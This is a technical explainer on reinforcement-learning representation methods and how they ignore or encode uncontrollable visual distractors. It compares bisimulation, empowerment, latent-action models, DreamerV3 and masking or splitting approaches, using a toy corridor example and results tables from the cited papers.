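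DBC also drops the maximum over actions and compares only the actions that the agent took. This can merge states that need different actions. Suppose only cell 2 gives a reward, and a well-trained agent moves right from cell 1 and left from cell 3. Both moves give no immediate reward and lead to cell 2, so the two cells are at distance zero. An encoder that matched these distances exactly would leave the agent unable to tell which way to go.

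Still, DBC worked well against distractors in its original tests. On simulated robots with plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs images was generally best, but DBC did substantially better than the alternatives once natural video played in the background. In a simulated highway task, a DBC agent drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from pixels. An encoder trained on a walking task also worked for standing and running. Zhang and colleagues didn't expect it to work for picking up objects, because a reward for walking doesn't train the encoder to represent them.

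DBC did less well in later tests by Bastankhah and colleagues, who trained it in a two-dimensional maze with five added noise inputs. Its codes changed little with noise that was independent at each step, but were much more sensitive to noise that was correlated over time. The forward model had learned to predict the correlated noise, so two observations that differed only in noise had different predicted futures, and the loss kept their codes apart. The exact metric would put these observations at distance zero, so the fault is in the training rather than the definition. When the reward depended only on the agent's horizontal position, the codes also became much less sensitive to its vertical position, as expected from the definition.

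*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation loss to a world model that predicts embeddings, so that planning can ignore irrelevant visual features.

### Replacing rewards with actions

Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, removed the dependence on rewards. They first train a one-step inverse encoder $h$ and then use the difference between its codes where bisimulation uses the difference between rewards:

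$$d(s_i, s_j) = (1-c)\,\|h(s_i) - h(s_j)\|_1 + c\; \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_j,a)\big)\right].$$

The average runs over uniformly random actions. A second encoder then learns codes whose distances match $d$.

The second term corrects the modulo-3 encoder, which gives cells 0 and 3 the same code. Moving left from cell 0 leaves the agent in cell 0, while moving left from cell 3 takes it to cell 2. Cells 0 and 2 have different codes, so the distance between cells 0 and 3 is no longer zero. The second term also restores the door between cells 2 and 3 to the representation, because moving right from cell 2 has a different result when the door is shut.

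However, the metric depends only on what happens next, so it can merge states that differ in how the agent reached them. In the railway example, one-step prediction requires different codes for L1 and R1, the two stations the train can reach directly from the junction. L2 and R2 can share a code. Both lead back to the junction whatever the agent does, so the distance between them is zero, even though the agent can choose which to visit. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their one-step encoder may miss some controllable features.

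They pretrained encoders on random actions without rewards, then had agents learn navigation tasks, including one in scans of real buildings. Agents with the new encoder learned faster than those with one-step or multi-step inverse encoders, and the gap widened when video clips played in the background of a maze. The multi-step encoder often gave similar codes to images with similar backgrounds. This is consistent with the Bayes argument, because an encoder without a strong enough bottleneck can keep information about the background even when it doesn't help.

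### Skills and empowerment

An agent without a reward can also try to gain as much influence over the world as possible. Empowerment measures that influence as the mutual information between the skill an agent follows and the state it ends up in:

$$\mathcal{E}(s_0) = \max_{p(z \mid s_0)} I(Z; S^+ \mid s_0).$$

A skill $z$ is a label for one policy, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $S^+$ is a later state. For example, an agent that starts in cell 2 and takes two steps can end in cell 0, 2 or 4. If it chooses "left, left", "left, right" and "right, right" equally often, its final cell identifies the skill and so provides $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of information. Adding "right, left" wouldn't help, because that skill also ends in cell 2. The television adds no information either, because each later frame is equally likely under every skill.

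In practice, a network called a discriminator predicts the skill from the first and last states, and the agent earns reward for making the skill easy to predict. Bastankhah and colleagues write the discriminator as $q(z \mid \phi(s_0), \psi(s^+))$, which gives two representations. The forward representation $\phi$ describes what the agent can do from a state, and the backward representation $\psi$ describes how the agent could have reached that state.

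The forward and backward representations can group states differently. L2 and R2 have the same forward representation because they have the same future, but different backward representations because different skills reach them. If a door is open or shut at random, the agent reaches cell 2 by the same actions either way, so the backward representation is the same, but the forward representation differs because an open door gives the agent more options. In one small system, forcing the two representations to group states in the same way reduced empowerment from 0.69 nats (one bit) to zero.

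#### What the theorems guarantee

Bastankhah and colleagues divide the state into a controllable part $y$, a part $w$ that affects $y$, and an irrelevant part $e$. They state in Theorem 5.4 that at least one set of skills with the highest possible empowerment ignores $e$ completely.

The final television frame alone contains no information about the skill, but it could help identify the skill when combined with the agent's position, if the agent had been reacting to the programme. Suppose the skills are easiest to tell apart when the programme ends on frame 17. For each skill, the proof constructs a new one that ignores the screen. At each step, the new skill picks actions with the average frequencies that the old one would have used in programmes ending on frame 17. It produces the same distribution of final positions as the old skill did in those programmes, so the new skills are at least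 as easy to tell apart as the old ones were on average.

The qualifier "at least one" is needed because maximizing empowerment can also produce skills that depend on the television. In a one-step version of the corridor, one skill could go left when the screen is bright and right when it is dark, while another did the reverse. Someone who saw the first image could still identify the skill from the agent's next cell, so these skills have an empowerment of one bit, just like "always left" and "always right". But the discriminator would need to know the brightness. To rule this out, Bastankhah and colleagues assume that training picks the policies whose actions depend least on the state, and that the representations contain only what is needed to identify the skill. They also assume that the television can get from any frame to any other. Under these assumptions, both representations ignore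 the television.

The representations must keep everything relevant as well as ignore the television. Proposition 5.7 shows that they can lose relevant information even when an agent uses both. The proof has two states, H and K, that every action reaches with equal probability. From either state, one action always leads to J and another always leads to L. A third action leads to J with probability 0.2 from H and 0.5 from K. An agent maximising empowerment never uses the third action, because its outcome is a blend of the other two, so both representations treat H and K as the same. In this example the agent doesn't lose access to any outcome, because it can produce the same blend by choosing randomly between the first two actions. But it can't correctly predict the outcome of the third action, which matters if that action takes less effort or earns more reward.

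Proposition 5.8 gives conditions under which the backward representation alone is enough. The relevant part of the state, $(y, w)$, must be deterministic, and for every pair of its values there must be a starting point from which the agent can reach either one in exactly $n$ steps. Because the moves are deterministic, a skill that ends in one of these states after $n$ steps can't end in the other, so you can tell from the final state which skills the agent might have followed. The corridor meets the condition with $n = 2$, but the railway doesn't meet it for any $n$ because the train can't reach L1 and L2 in the same number of steps from the same place. Empowerment therefore has the same problem with periodic systems that Levine and colleagues found in AC-State.

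#### Maze, Ant and kitchen

Bastankhah and colleagues tested the idea with METRA, an existing skill-learning algorithm. They used a point that moves through a maze, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, and a robot in a kitchen that the agent sees through a camera. They gave each one extra noise inputs that were correlated over time:

| Environment | Original inputs | Added noise inputs |
|---|---|---|
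| Point maze | 2 | 5 |
| Ant | 29 | 10 |
| Kitchen | 64 × 64 colour image | 10 × 10 × 3 values |

They changed one input at a time and measured how much the representation varied. In all three environments, changing a state input produced at least about 1,000 times more variance than changing a noise input. Since variance is a squared quantity, a typical change was at least about 30 times larger. Agents that learned tasks from the frozen representation earned substantially more reward than agents that learned from the noisy inputs.

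In the maze, a linear formula could recover the agent's position almost perfectly from the representation. The representation also ignored time-correlated noise after training only with independent noise, and it still ignored noise with much larger networks. These results suggest that the extra assumptions about minimal policies and representations may not matter much in practice. To test Proposition 5.8 directly, the researchers computed the best skills in 50 random five-state systems that met its conditions, and no two states had the same backward representation.

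These tests were easier than tests with camera images of the corridor would be, because the noise was in separate inputs instead of appearing behind or over the agent. METRA also uses a symmetric design for the forward and backward representations, which is inadvisable according to the theory. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that skill learning ignores noise than that the two representations have separate roles.

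Bastankhah and colleagues also trained AC-State in a maze with one noise input, using actions that combined movement towards a goal with a push that depended on the noise. When the actions were 95% independent of the noise, AC-State's representation largely ignored it. As independence fell to 60% and then 20%, the representation encoded more of the noise, as expected from the Bayes argument. Uniformly random actions would avoid this problem, but they explore large environments poorly, whereas empowerment also guides exploration. Bastankhah and colleagues say they weren't trying to compare overall performance, and these comparisons covered only simple mazes.

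### Comparing an action with doing nothing

A single code for the whole controllable state doesn't separate the variables that make it up. Suppose the corridor agent also carries a torch that it can switch on and off. There are now ten controllable states, but an agent that represents position and torch as separate variables can learn about each one independently. In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) try to recover such variables from images, using a method called Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF).

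ACF needs an action $a_0$ that does nothing, and it assumes that most actions affect only a few variables. It compares how likely an observed change is after action $a$ with how likely it would have been after waiting. If $a$ affects only variable $j$, then

$$\frac{P(o' \mid o, a)}{P(o' \mid o, a_0)} = \frac{P_j(s'_j \mid s, a)}{P_j(s'_j \mid s, a_0)}.$$

$P$ is the probability of the next image $o'$ given the current image $o$, and $P_j$ is the probability of the next value of variable $j$ given the current state $s$. Everything that the action doesn't affect has the same probability in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The television therefore cancels, and the ratio depends only on the torch when the agent presses the torch's switch and only on position when it moves right.

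A network learns these ratios through classifiers trained to distinguish the effects of one action from those of others. Another loss trains it to predict the action from consecutive codes, and a third trains it to pick out the true next code from a set of alternatives. This third loss encourages the encoder to keep a predictable television programme, even though the ratios don't depend on it.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that ACF recovers each independently controllable variable, up to reordering and rescaling, under several conditions. The state must be continuous, the mapping from states to images must be smooth and reversible, and every variable must have some action that changes it in a way that waiting doesn't. The learned solution must also be sparse, meaning that the ratio for each action depends on at most one latent variable. Sparsity is a property of the trained result,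 so nobody can guarantee it in advance, and they only conjecture that the classifiers encourage it.

ACF was tested on images from a taxi game, a four-room maze and DoorKey, where the agent has to use a key to open a door. Each learned variable was matched to a true one and scored on how well it predicted that variable, where 1 is perfect. ACF did better than the compared methods in all three environments, but in DoorKey, the hardest, its average score was only 0.57. Learned variables also contained information about other true variables, with an average score of 0.25 where the ideal is 0.

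The comparison with waiting may not explain most of this result. Without the ratio loss, the DoorKey score was still 0.51, and the difference is small compared with the variation between training runs. Without the loss that predicts the next code, the score fell to 0.20. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the door's position, which the agent needs to know but can't change. ACF can't isolate such a variable, because the variable behaves the same whether the agent acts or waits. ACF would have the same problem with the corridor's automatic door. It therefore finds the variables an agent can control, but the controllable state may also contain others.

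### Video without recorded actions

The internet has far more video than records of the actions people took during filming. In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) proved that an agent can efficiently recover the latent state from video alone by predicting later frames, if the noise is independent at each step. When the noise is correlated over time, however, learning from video can take exponentially more data than learning from recordings that include actions.

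Suppose nine screens beside the corridor each show another agent wandering through an identical corridor. All ten agents move in the same random way, so video alone can't show which one we control. An encoder that keeps one position has a one in ten chance of keeping the right one, and an encoder that keeps all ten needs $5^{10}$ codes, or nearly 10 million. More video doesn't help identify our agent, but a short record of its actions does, because only its movements will keep matching that record.

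CRAFT, the 2025 method by Levine, Stone and Zhang, avoids this problem by using videos of two agents that behave differently. Suppose both start in cell 2. The first goes right 80% of the time and the second 40% of the time, and otherwise they go left. A classifier sees two consecutive images and guesses which agent made the move. With equal numbers of videos from each agent, the probability that it was the first agent is $0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3$ after a move to cell 3 and $0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4$ after a move to cell 1. The classifier therefore needs to distinguish cells 1 and 3.

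The television doesn't help the classifier tell the two agents apart, just as it doesn't help predict actions, because its frames are equally likely in both sets of videos. The same is true of the wanderers on the screens. But if the agents behaved identically in some cell, the classifier would learn nothing from their moves there, so the guarantee requires their choices to differ in every state. It also requires both agents to ignore the distractors. Internet videos of people are unlikely to meet either condition exactly.

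### Why latent-action models encode distractors

Latent-action models try to fill in the missing record of actions. An inverse model looks at two consecutive observations, $o$ and $o'$, and produces a short code $z$, the latent action. A forward model then predicts the second observation from the first observation and $z$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|o' - \hat{o}'\|^2\right],$$

where $\hat{o}'$ is the prediction. The hope is that $z$ will come to represent the agent's action, since that is the new information needed to predict what happens next. A small set of videos with known actions can then teach a decoder to translate $z$ into real actions.

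This works if the agent is the only thing that moves. With a television in view, the television's next frame is also new information, and $z$ is the only way to pass it to the forward model. If the screen takes up more of the image than the agent does, encoding that frame reduces the error more than encoding the action.

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* proves this for linear models whose observations vary with the exogenous state in every direction. If a model's latent action $z$ didn't depend on the next television frame, its predictions would miss all the variation that the frame causes. The inverse model receives $o'$ as input, so it could lower the error by copying into $z$ whatever part of that variation the forward model can reproduce. The best possible model must therefore have a latent action that depends on the frame.

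The paper also tested this on real robot videos. The researchers paired videos showing the same movement with different robot bodies, and inferred $z$ from the first image of one video and the second image of the other. The forward model then drew something close to the other robot, whereas it would have kept the original one if $z$ had contained only the action. The squared error in predicting the original robot's next image rose about fivefold compared with normal use, which shows that $z$ contained the robot's appearance.

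#### Better visual encoders

According to *Why Latent Actions Fail*, the strength of the exogenous noise is the product of how often the exogenous state changes and how much each change alters the observation. Nobody can stop the television from changing, but a visual encoder that responds less to it reduces the second factor. The researchers compared raw pixels with features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, on the robot videos. They also tried two changes to the training loss. One predicts the next image of one video using a latent action from a matching video with a different exogenous state, and the other trains the latent action to predict the true action. They then measured how well a linear formula could recover the robot's movement from $z$, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average:

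| Training | Error in recovering the movement |
|---|---|
| Standard loss on pixels | 0.42 |
| Matching videos added | 0.36 |
| DINOv2 features | 0.32 |
| True actions added | 0.12 |

Better features removed about a quarter of the error, while action labels removed more than two thirds. In a separate test on a simulated running robot, with changing colours and a moving camera, an encoder trained together with the latent-action model raised the normalised return from 0.05 to 0.15. Predicting optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel, raised it to 0.18. These are large relative gains, but none of the resulting policies performed well.

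#### Masks

*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) counts prediction errors only on the pixels that belong to the agent. Its method, MaskLAM, starts from LAPO, a standard latent-action model, and marks those pixels with an existing image-segmentation model, SAM 2.1. Encoding the television can't reduce the error on the agent's pixels, so it no longer lowers the training loss. The inverse model still receives the whole image, so it can use things like the ground under a robot's feet.

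They tested MaskLAM on four simulated movement tasks from the Distracting Control Suite and ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, all with video playing in the background. They compared it with a method that divides the image into objects (LAPO-Slots) and one that trains with 128,000 true action labels (LAOM-Labels). The return and success rate below are fractions of what the expert who made the videos achieved:

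| Method | Action error, Control Suite | Return, Control Suite | Action error, Meta-World | Success rate, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| LAPO-Slots | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| MaskLAM with SAM masks | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| LAOM-Labels | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

Masks helped most in the Control Suite, where they more than halved the action error and raised the return more than fourfold. LAOM-Labels still had a much higher return there, despite almost the same action error. Fechner and colleagues suspect that its latent actions work better when the policy drifts away from the situations in the videos. In Meta-World, MaskLAM did better than LAOM-Labels, but dividing the image into objects gave the same success rate as MaskLAM.

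The masks didn't have to be precise. MaskLAM did about as well with SAM's masks as with perfect ones from the simulator, and in Meta-World its action error stayed below that of the other label-free methods when the researchers shrank or expanded the masks by up to three pixels. It also reached nearly its best Meta-World performance with only 2,000 labelled actions for the decoder, while LAPO needed almost 100 times as many to match it.

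MaskLAM is consistent with the hardness result for video because the mask adds information that the video alone lacks. Someone draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and SAM tracks the agent from there. With nine other wanderers on the screens, that box would identify which of the ten to track, but not what else belongs in the controllable state. The corridor's door lies outside the mask, so training encourages the model to represent it only when it helps predict the agent's own pixels.

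## How does this differ from learning a world model by reconstructing images?

A latent-action model encodes the television because it has to predict the whole next image. Many of the strongest agents that learn from images are trained with a similar requirement, because they use a reconstruction-based world model, a learned simulator trained partly by decoding its latent state back into the observation. The agent practises inside the simulator, so it needs fewer steps in the real environment. The best-known example is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues applied to more than 150 tasks without changing its settings (*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, 2025).

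### How DreamerV3 works

DreamerV3's latent state has two parts, a memory $h_t$ and a code $z_t$ for the current image $x_t$. Three networks produce them:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t).$$

The sequence model $f$ updates the memory using the last code and action. The encoder $q$ then produces a new code from the image, and the dynamics predictor $p$ predicts the same code from the memory alone. For example, if the corridor agent goes right from cell 2, the memory contains enough information to predict "cell 3" before the next image arrives. The memory also helps when a pillar hides a cell.

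Further networks use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to predict the reward $r_t$, whether the episode continues ($c_t$), and the image itself. The network that predicts the image is the decoder. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, where

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\log p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \log p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \log p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t),$$

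$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big).$$

Because $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a quantity that training treats as fixed, the dynamics loss moves the predictor towards the encoder's codes, while the representation loss moves the codes towards ones that are easier to predict. Codes that contain no information would be the easiest to predict, so the encoder could learn to produce them, a failure called representation collapse. To guard against this, both losses have no effect when the mismatch is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

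The policy learns from imagined trajectories. Training starts from the latent state of a stored image. A network called the actor picks an action, the sequence model and dynamics predictor produce the next latent state, and the reward predictor supplies a reward. This repeats for up to 16 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the value $v_t$ of the rewards still to come, and DreamerV3 combines the two sources:

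$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t\left((1-\lambda)\, v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\right).$$

Here $\gamma = 0.997$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much the return depends on further imagined steps instead of the critic. Training then makes an action more likely if its return was higher than the critic's estimate.

The agent imagines entirely in the latent space, without decoding images. The decoder affects the policy only through the information it trains the encoder to keep.

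### Why a large television attracts capacity

Suppose the camera image is 64 × 64 pixels, of which the agent covers 16 and the television covers 1,024. The television then contributes 64 times as many error terms to the reconstruction loss as the agent does. If each wrong pixel adds the same amount to the loss on average, leaving out the agent adds no more than getting 1.6% of the television's pixels wrong.

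The representation loss discourages codes that are hard to predict, but it is usually too weak to remove a television that shows frames in random order. Suppose the reconstruction loss is half the squared error, and guessing the average frame is wrong by about 0.2 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Encoding the correct frame then reduces the reconstruction loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2^2 \times 3{,}072 \approx 61$ nats. Specifying one frame out of 1,000 takes $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ nats, and the weight of 0.1 reduces the penalty on the encoder to about 0.7. By the same calculation, drawing the agent reduces the reconstruction loss by only about 1 nat.

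The latent state can still represent the agent when a television carries much of the weight in the reconstruction loss. In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) ran a version of DreamerV3 whose code has 32 symbols with 32 possible values each, enough for 160 bits. The agent's cell in the corridor and the television's frame need only about 12 bits together, so the code has room for both, and the likely problem is under-abstraction, meaning that the state keeps the irrelevant frame too. Natural video contains far more detail than any such code can hold, so information about the agent has to compete with it for space.

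Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, found signs of this competition in an earlier version of Dreamer. They trained world models of half, normal and double size on a running task with a simulated cheetah. Model size made little difference when the background was plain. Performance was much worse with a complex background, but improved as the model grew. Since the task was the same, they concluded that the background was using up the extra capacity. The decoded images supported this, since they showed the background video but missed the agent's outline.

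Zhang and colleagues later measured what information DreamerV3 keeps in its latent state. In their NoisyShape environment, the agent's actions change the colour, size and type of a geometric shape, while the shape's position and the background video frame change at random. The latent state contained the position almost exactly, although the position is useless for predicting anything. A classifier could identify the type of shape from the latent state only 69% of the time. This fell to 29% after 15 imagined steps, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

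### What the decoder needs and what action prediction needs

An action-prediction loss doesn't depend on area. It has one term for each pair of images, whether the agent covers 16 pixels or 1,600. The two training signals therefore require different information from the latent state, as the corridor shows:

| Visible feature | Needed to redraw the image? | Needed to predict the first action of a multi-step trip? |
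|---|---|---|
| The agent's cell | Yes, but with little weight | Yes |
| The television frame | Yes, with great weight | No |
| The automatic door | Yes | Yes |
| Wall colour that never changes | No, because the decoder can memorise it | No |
| The agent's own colour, if it varies between episodes | Yes | No |

A model that reconstructs images perfectly keeps every visible detail that distinguishes them, so it can't merge two cells that look different. In practice, an imperfect model can lose a small but important object, because omitting it barely changes the reconstruction loss. Action prediction isn't biased against small objects in this way, but a one-step inverse model can lose a door or merge distant cells.

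### Splitting the latent state but still decoding

Several methods keep the decoder but split the latent state in two, so that one part can encode the television and the policy can use only the other. The difficulty is deciding which part each piece of information belongs in.

#### Task Informed Abstractions

Fu and colleagues' method, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), makes the division by reward. It trains a task model with latent state $s^+$ and a distractor model with latent state $s^-$. Each draws an image, and a learned mask $M$ combines them pixel by pixel:

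$$\hat{o} = M \odot \hat{o}^+ + (1 - M) \odot \hat{o}^-.$$

The task model must also predict the reward. A separate network is trained to predict the reward from $s^-$, and the distractor model is trained to make those predictions worse. These objectives alone would be satisfied if $s^-$ were empty and the task model reconstructed the whole image, so TIA also trains the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image by itself. The policy takes only $s^+$ as input.

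If cell 4 gives a reward, the agent's position helps predict the reward and belongs in $s^+$, while the television can go in $s^-$. But if the agent were rewarded whenever football was on, the television would have to move to $s^+$, even though the agent still couldn't control it. Both models receive the agent's actions, so TIA doesn't separate what the agent controls from what it doesn't.

TIA did better than Dreamer on three simulated robot tasks with driving videos in the background. It also did better than Deep Bisimulation for Control, which uses rewards without a decoder. However, its two models are hard to balance. Early in training, when rewards are rare and noisy, the distractor model can end up reconstructing the whole image, so the task model captures nothing useful. On the robot tasks, Fu and colleagues had to choose the loss weights separately for each environment.

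#### Denoised MDPs

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, sort information by both controllability and reward. Their example is a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight, scaring away a bird, while a plane crosses the sky:

| | Affects the reward | Doesn't affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | Curtain | Bird |
| **Uncontrollable** | Weather | Plane |

The best action is to open the curtain whatever the weather, so the person needs to consider only the curtain. Wang and colleagues express this with three latent variables:

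$$p(x' \mid x, a)\; p(y' \mid y)\; p(z' \mid x', y', z, a), \qquad r = r_x(x) + r_y(y).$$

The curtain belongs in $x$, the weather and the plane in $y$, and the bird in $z$, which can depend on all three but affects only itself. The policy uses only $x$. Ignoring the weather is safe because its reward is added to the curtain's. Ignoring a traffic light wouldn't be safe, because the penalty depends on both the light and what the driver does.

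These equations would still hold if $x$ contained everything, which is the problem that minimality solves in the Ex-BMDP. Wang and colleagues solve it by charging more for information in $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + (1 + c)\,\mathrm{KL}_x + \mathrm{KL}_y + \mathrm{KL}_z.$$

Each KL term measures how much information the images add about that variable beyond what its own dynamics predict. All three variables help reconstruct the image, so an unpredictable television frame goes into $y$, where it adds a smaller KL penalty than in $x$. The agent's cell stays in $x$ because the dynamics of $y$ don't depend on the actions. If the agent moves at random, encoding its next cell in $y$ would add about 0.7 nats of KL at every step, whereas the dynamics of $x$ can predict the cell exactly.

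Wang and colleagues mostly tested a simpler version without $z$, because the full version took longer to train and sometimes performed worse. The simpler version keeps the bird along with the curtain, so its target is close to the controllable state of the Ex-BMDP. They compared it with Dreamer and TIA on three simulated control tasks, with five runs of each. The average returns were:

| Distractor | Denoised MDP | Dreamer | TIA |
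|---|---|---|---|
| None | 801 | 849 | 770 |
| Video background | 598 | 228 | 407 |
| Video background and a sensor that reacts to it | 563 | 212 | 261 |
| Video background and a shaking camera | 254 | 99 | 152 |

The last two rows show where TIA's design fails. The faulty sensor makes the reward depend on the background, so TIA can't treat the background as a distractor. A shaking camera moves the agent and the background together, so no mask can separate the shaking from the agent.

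Another test put a large television playing natural videos in view of a robot arm, which earned reward by pressing a button that turned the picture green. The Denoised MDP kept the arm, the button and the greenness of the picture in $x$, and put the rest of the video content in $y$. The screen showed both useful and irrelevant information, so covering it would have removed the greenness that the robot needed.

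### Recent tests with video distractors

Researchers often say their methods keep what is "relevant", which can mean what the agent controls, what brings reward, or what is predictable. A television programme may be highly predictable even though the agent neither controls it nor gets reward from it. These differences matter when distractors resemble what a method is designed to keep.

#### StarWM

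Zhang and colleagues' method, StarWM, changes DreamerV3's encoder and decoder. It lays an 8 × 8 grid over the image features and learns four attention maps, which mark the regions that may enter the latent state. A separate background network helps reconstruct the rest of the image, but the agent doesn't use it during imagination. The reconstruction loss can't change the maps, so they can't learn to select a television just because it is large.

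Two other losses train the maps. One, from a one-step inverse model, favours regions that reveal the agent's action. The other, a contrastive loss, gives consecutive images similar features and randomly chosen images different ones, which favours anything that stays consistent over time. The default version therefore selects what is controllable or predictable. A variant, StarWM-R, also selects what is relevant to reward.

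Zhang and colleagues tested both on six simulated control tasks with real video filling the background. In one setting the video played normally. In the other, each step showed a random frame from the same clip. One comparison method, Iso-Dream++, extends the work of Pan, Zhu and colleagues, who use inverse dynamics to divide the latent state into controllable and uncontrollable branches. Another, R2-Dreamer, has no decoder and instead reduces redundancy between features. Averaged over the six tasks and three runs of each, the returns were:

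| Method | Video in order | Random frames |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 165 | 247 |
| Denoised MDP | 96 | 109 |
| Iso-Dream++ | 55 | 105 |
| R2-Dreamer | 574 | 140 |
| StarWM | 437 | 472 |
| StarWM-R | 538 | 542 |

(The agents trained for 3 million steps with ordered video and 1 million with random frames, so the columns aren't directly comparable.)

Without a video, DreamerV3 averaged 826 and StarWM 794. Both scored about 555 on one of these tasks, Finger Spin, where the original DreamerV3 scored 886. The reimplementation they share is therefore weak on at least that task.

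Which method is best depends on the order of the video frames. R2-Dreamer did best with ordered video but did worse than DreamerV3 with random frames. StarWM's contrastive loss works better with random frames. In Reacher, the loss can select the target because it stays still within an episode, but an ordered video is also consistent over time, so it fits the loss just as well and can attract the attention maps. StarWM scored 690 on this task with random frames but only 391 with ordered video. Adding reward prediction raised the score with ordered video to 789.

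Reward also helped on a task where the agent moves a cup to catch a ball hanging from it. The ball is part of the controllable state, but a one-step inverse model can usually infer the action from the cup alone. With random frames, StarWM scored 98 and StarWM-R scored 303. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell from observations alone whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters to the task.

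The Denoised MDP's poor results are surprising because it did far better than Dreamer in the 2022 comparison. The tasks and videos were different, and Zhang and colleagues used the method's recommended default settings, which may not have been the best for this test. Still, even if a division is sound in theory, a network won't necessarily learn it under new conditions.

#### TaskSense

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) filters the image before it reaches the encoder. A network predicts an 8 × 8 mask from the previous latent state, and the model encodes and reconstructs only the masked image. A penalty keeps the mask small, while a one-step inverse loss makes it retain whatever reveals the action. TaskSense therefore selects what the agent can control, though Islam and Huber acknowledge that they treat this as equivalent to what matters for the task.

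They compared it with DreamerV3 on six tasks, with 500,000 steps and five runs of each:

| Task | TaskSense, plain | DreamerV3, plain | TaskSense, distractors | DreamerV3, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 865 | 849 | 140 | 125 |
| Cheetah Run | 755 | 885 | 402 | 267 |
| Hopper Hop | 221 | 266 | 2 | 1 |
| Walker Stand | 977 | 977 | 972 | 966 |
| Walker Walk | 959 | 963 | 894 | 738 |
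| Walker Run | 474 | 724 | 531 | 286 |
| Average | 708 | 777 | 490 | 397 |

TaskSense's average was 23% higher than DreamerV3's with distractors and 9% lower without them. Nearly all the gain came from three tasks, and both methods failed at Cartpole Swingup and Hopper Hop with distractors. Islam and Huber say that TaskSense matches DreamerV3 on the plain tasks, but it scored much lower on Cheetah Run and Walker Run.

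The distractors were background images chosen independently at every step. Islam and Huber consider this harder than playing a video in order, but it doesn't test the time-correlated distractors that the Ex-BMDP was designed to handle. StarWM's results suggest that such distractors could matter, although they should affect an inverse loss less than a contrastive one.

#### Contrastive World Models

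Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, removes the decoder from the 2020 version of Dreamer. The replacement loss trains the latent state $s_t$, together with the next actions, to identify patches of a future image among patches from other images. This raises a lower bound on

$$I\left([s_t, a_{t:t+h}];\, o_{t+h}\right),$$

the information that the state and actions contain about the observation $h$ steps later. The target is thus what is predictable, with a reward predictor trained alongside it.

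Li tested the method on three control tasks with plain backgrounds, bouncing coloured balls, and natural colour video, using three runs of each. With plain backgrounds, the method finished about level with Dreamer. With the balls, it matched or exceeded Dreamer on two tasks, and with natural video it did substantially better on all three. It also trained faster because it had no decoder. Li reports the returns as learning curves and doesn't compare the method with DreamerV3.

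The objective itself doesn't explain all of this success. A predictable television programme or bouncing ball helps identify the correct image, as it does with HOMER's classifier, so the loss rewards an encoder that keeps information about it. Li suggests that matching many small patches makes distractors less useful, but these experiments don't test that explanation separately.

### The case for reconstruction

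Reconstruction provides a lot of training information even when the agent never receives a reward. A model that reconstructs a 64 × 64 colour image must predict 12,288 values, whereas an inverse model predicts one action per pair of images. Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals from reaching DreamerV3's latent state on 14 tasks, and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards and values.

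A representation trained to predict rewards can also leave out details that the policy needs. Fu and colleagues give the example of a simulated humanoid rewarded for moving forward. The position of its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the best action may require its full pose. They argue that inverse models can also capture too little. When a robot arm pushes an object, features of the object are harder to learn than features of the arm, although the agent can control both.

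A model that keeps more than the current task needs can be useful later. If the corridor agent's next task is to press a button whenever football is on television, a reconstruction-based model may already represent the programme, while a state that keeps only what the agent can control does not. However, the agent with the reconstruction-based model also has to represent the programme during every earlier task.

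The decoder also lets people inspect what the model has learned. Given five images and a sequence of actions, DreamerV3 can draw its predictions for the next 45 frames. An engineer can see in these frames whether the agent has vanished or an object has moved through a wall. A missing agent is a clear sign of a problem, though a realistic picture doesn't prove that the policy uses the right information.

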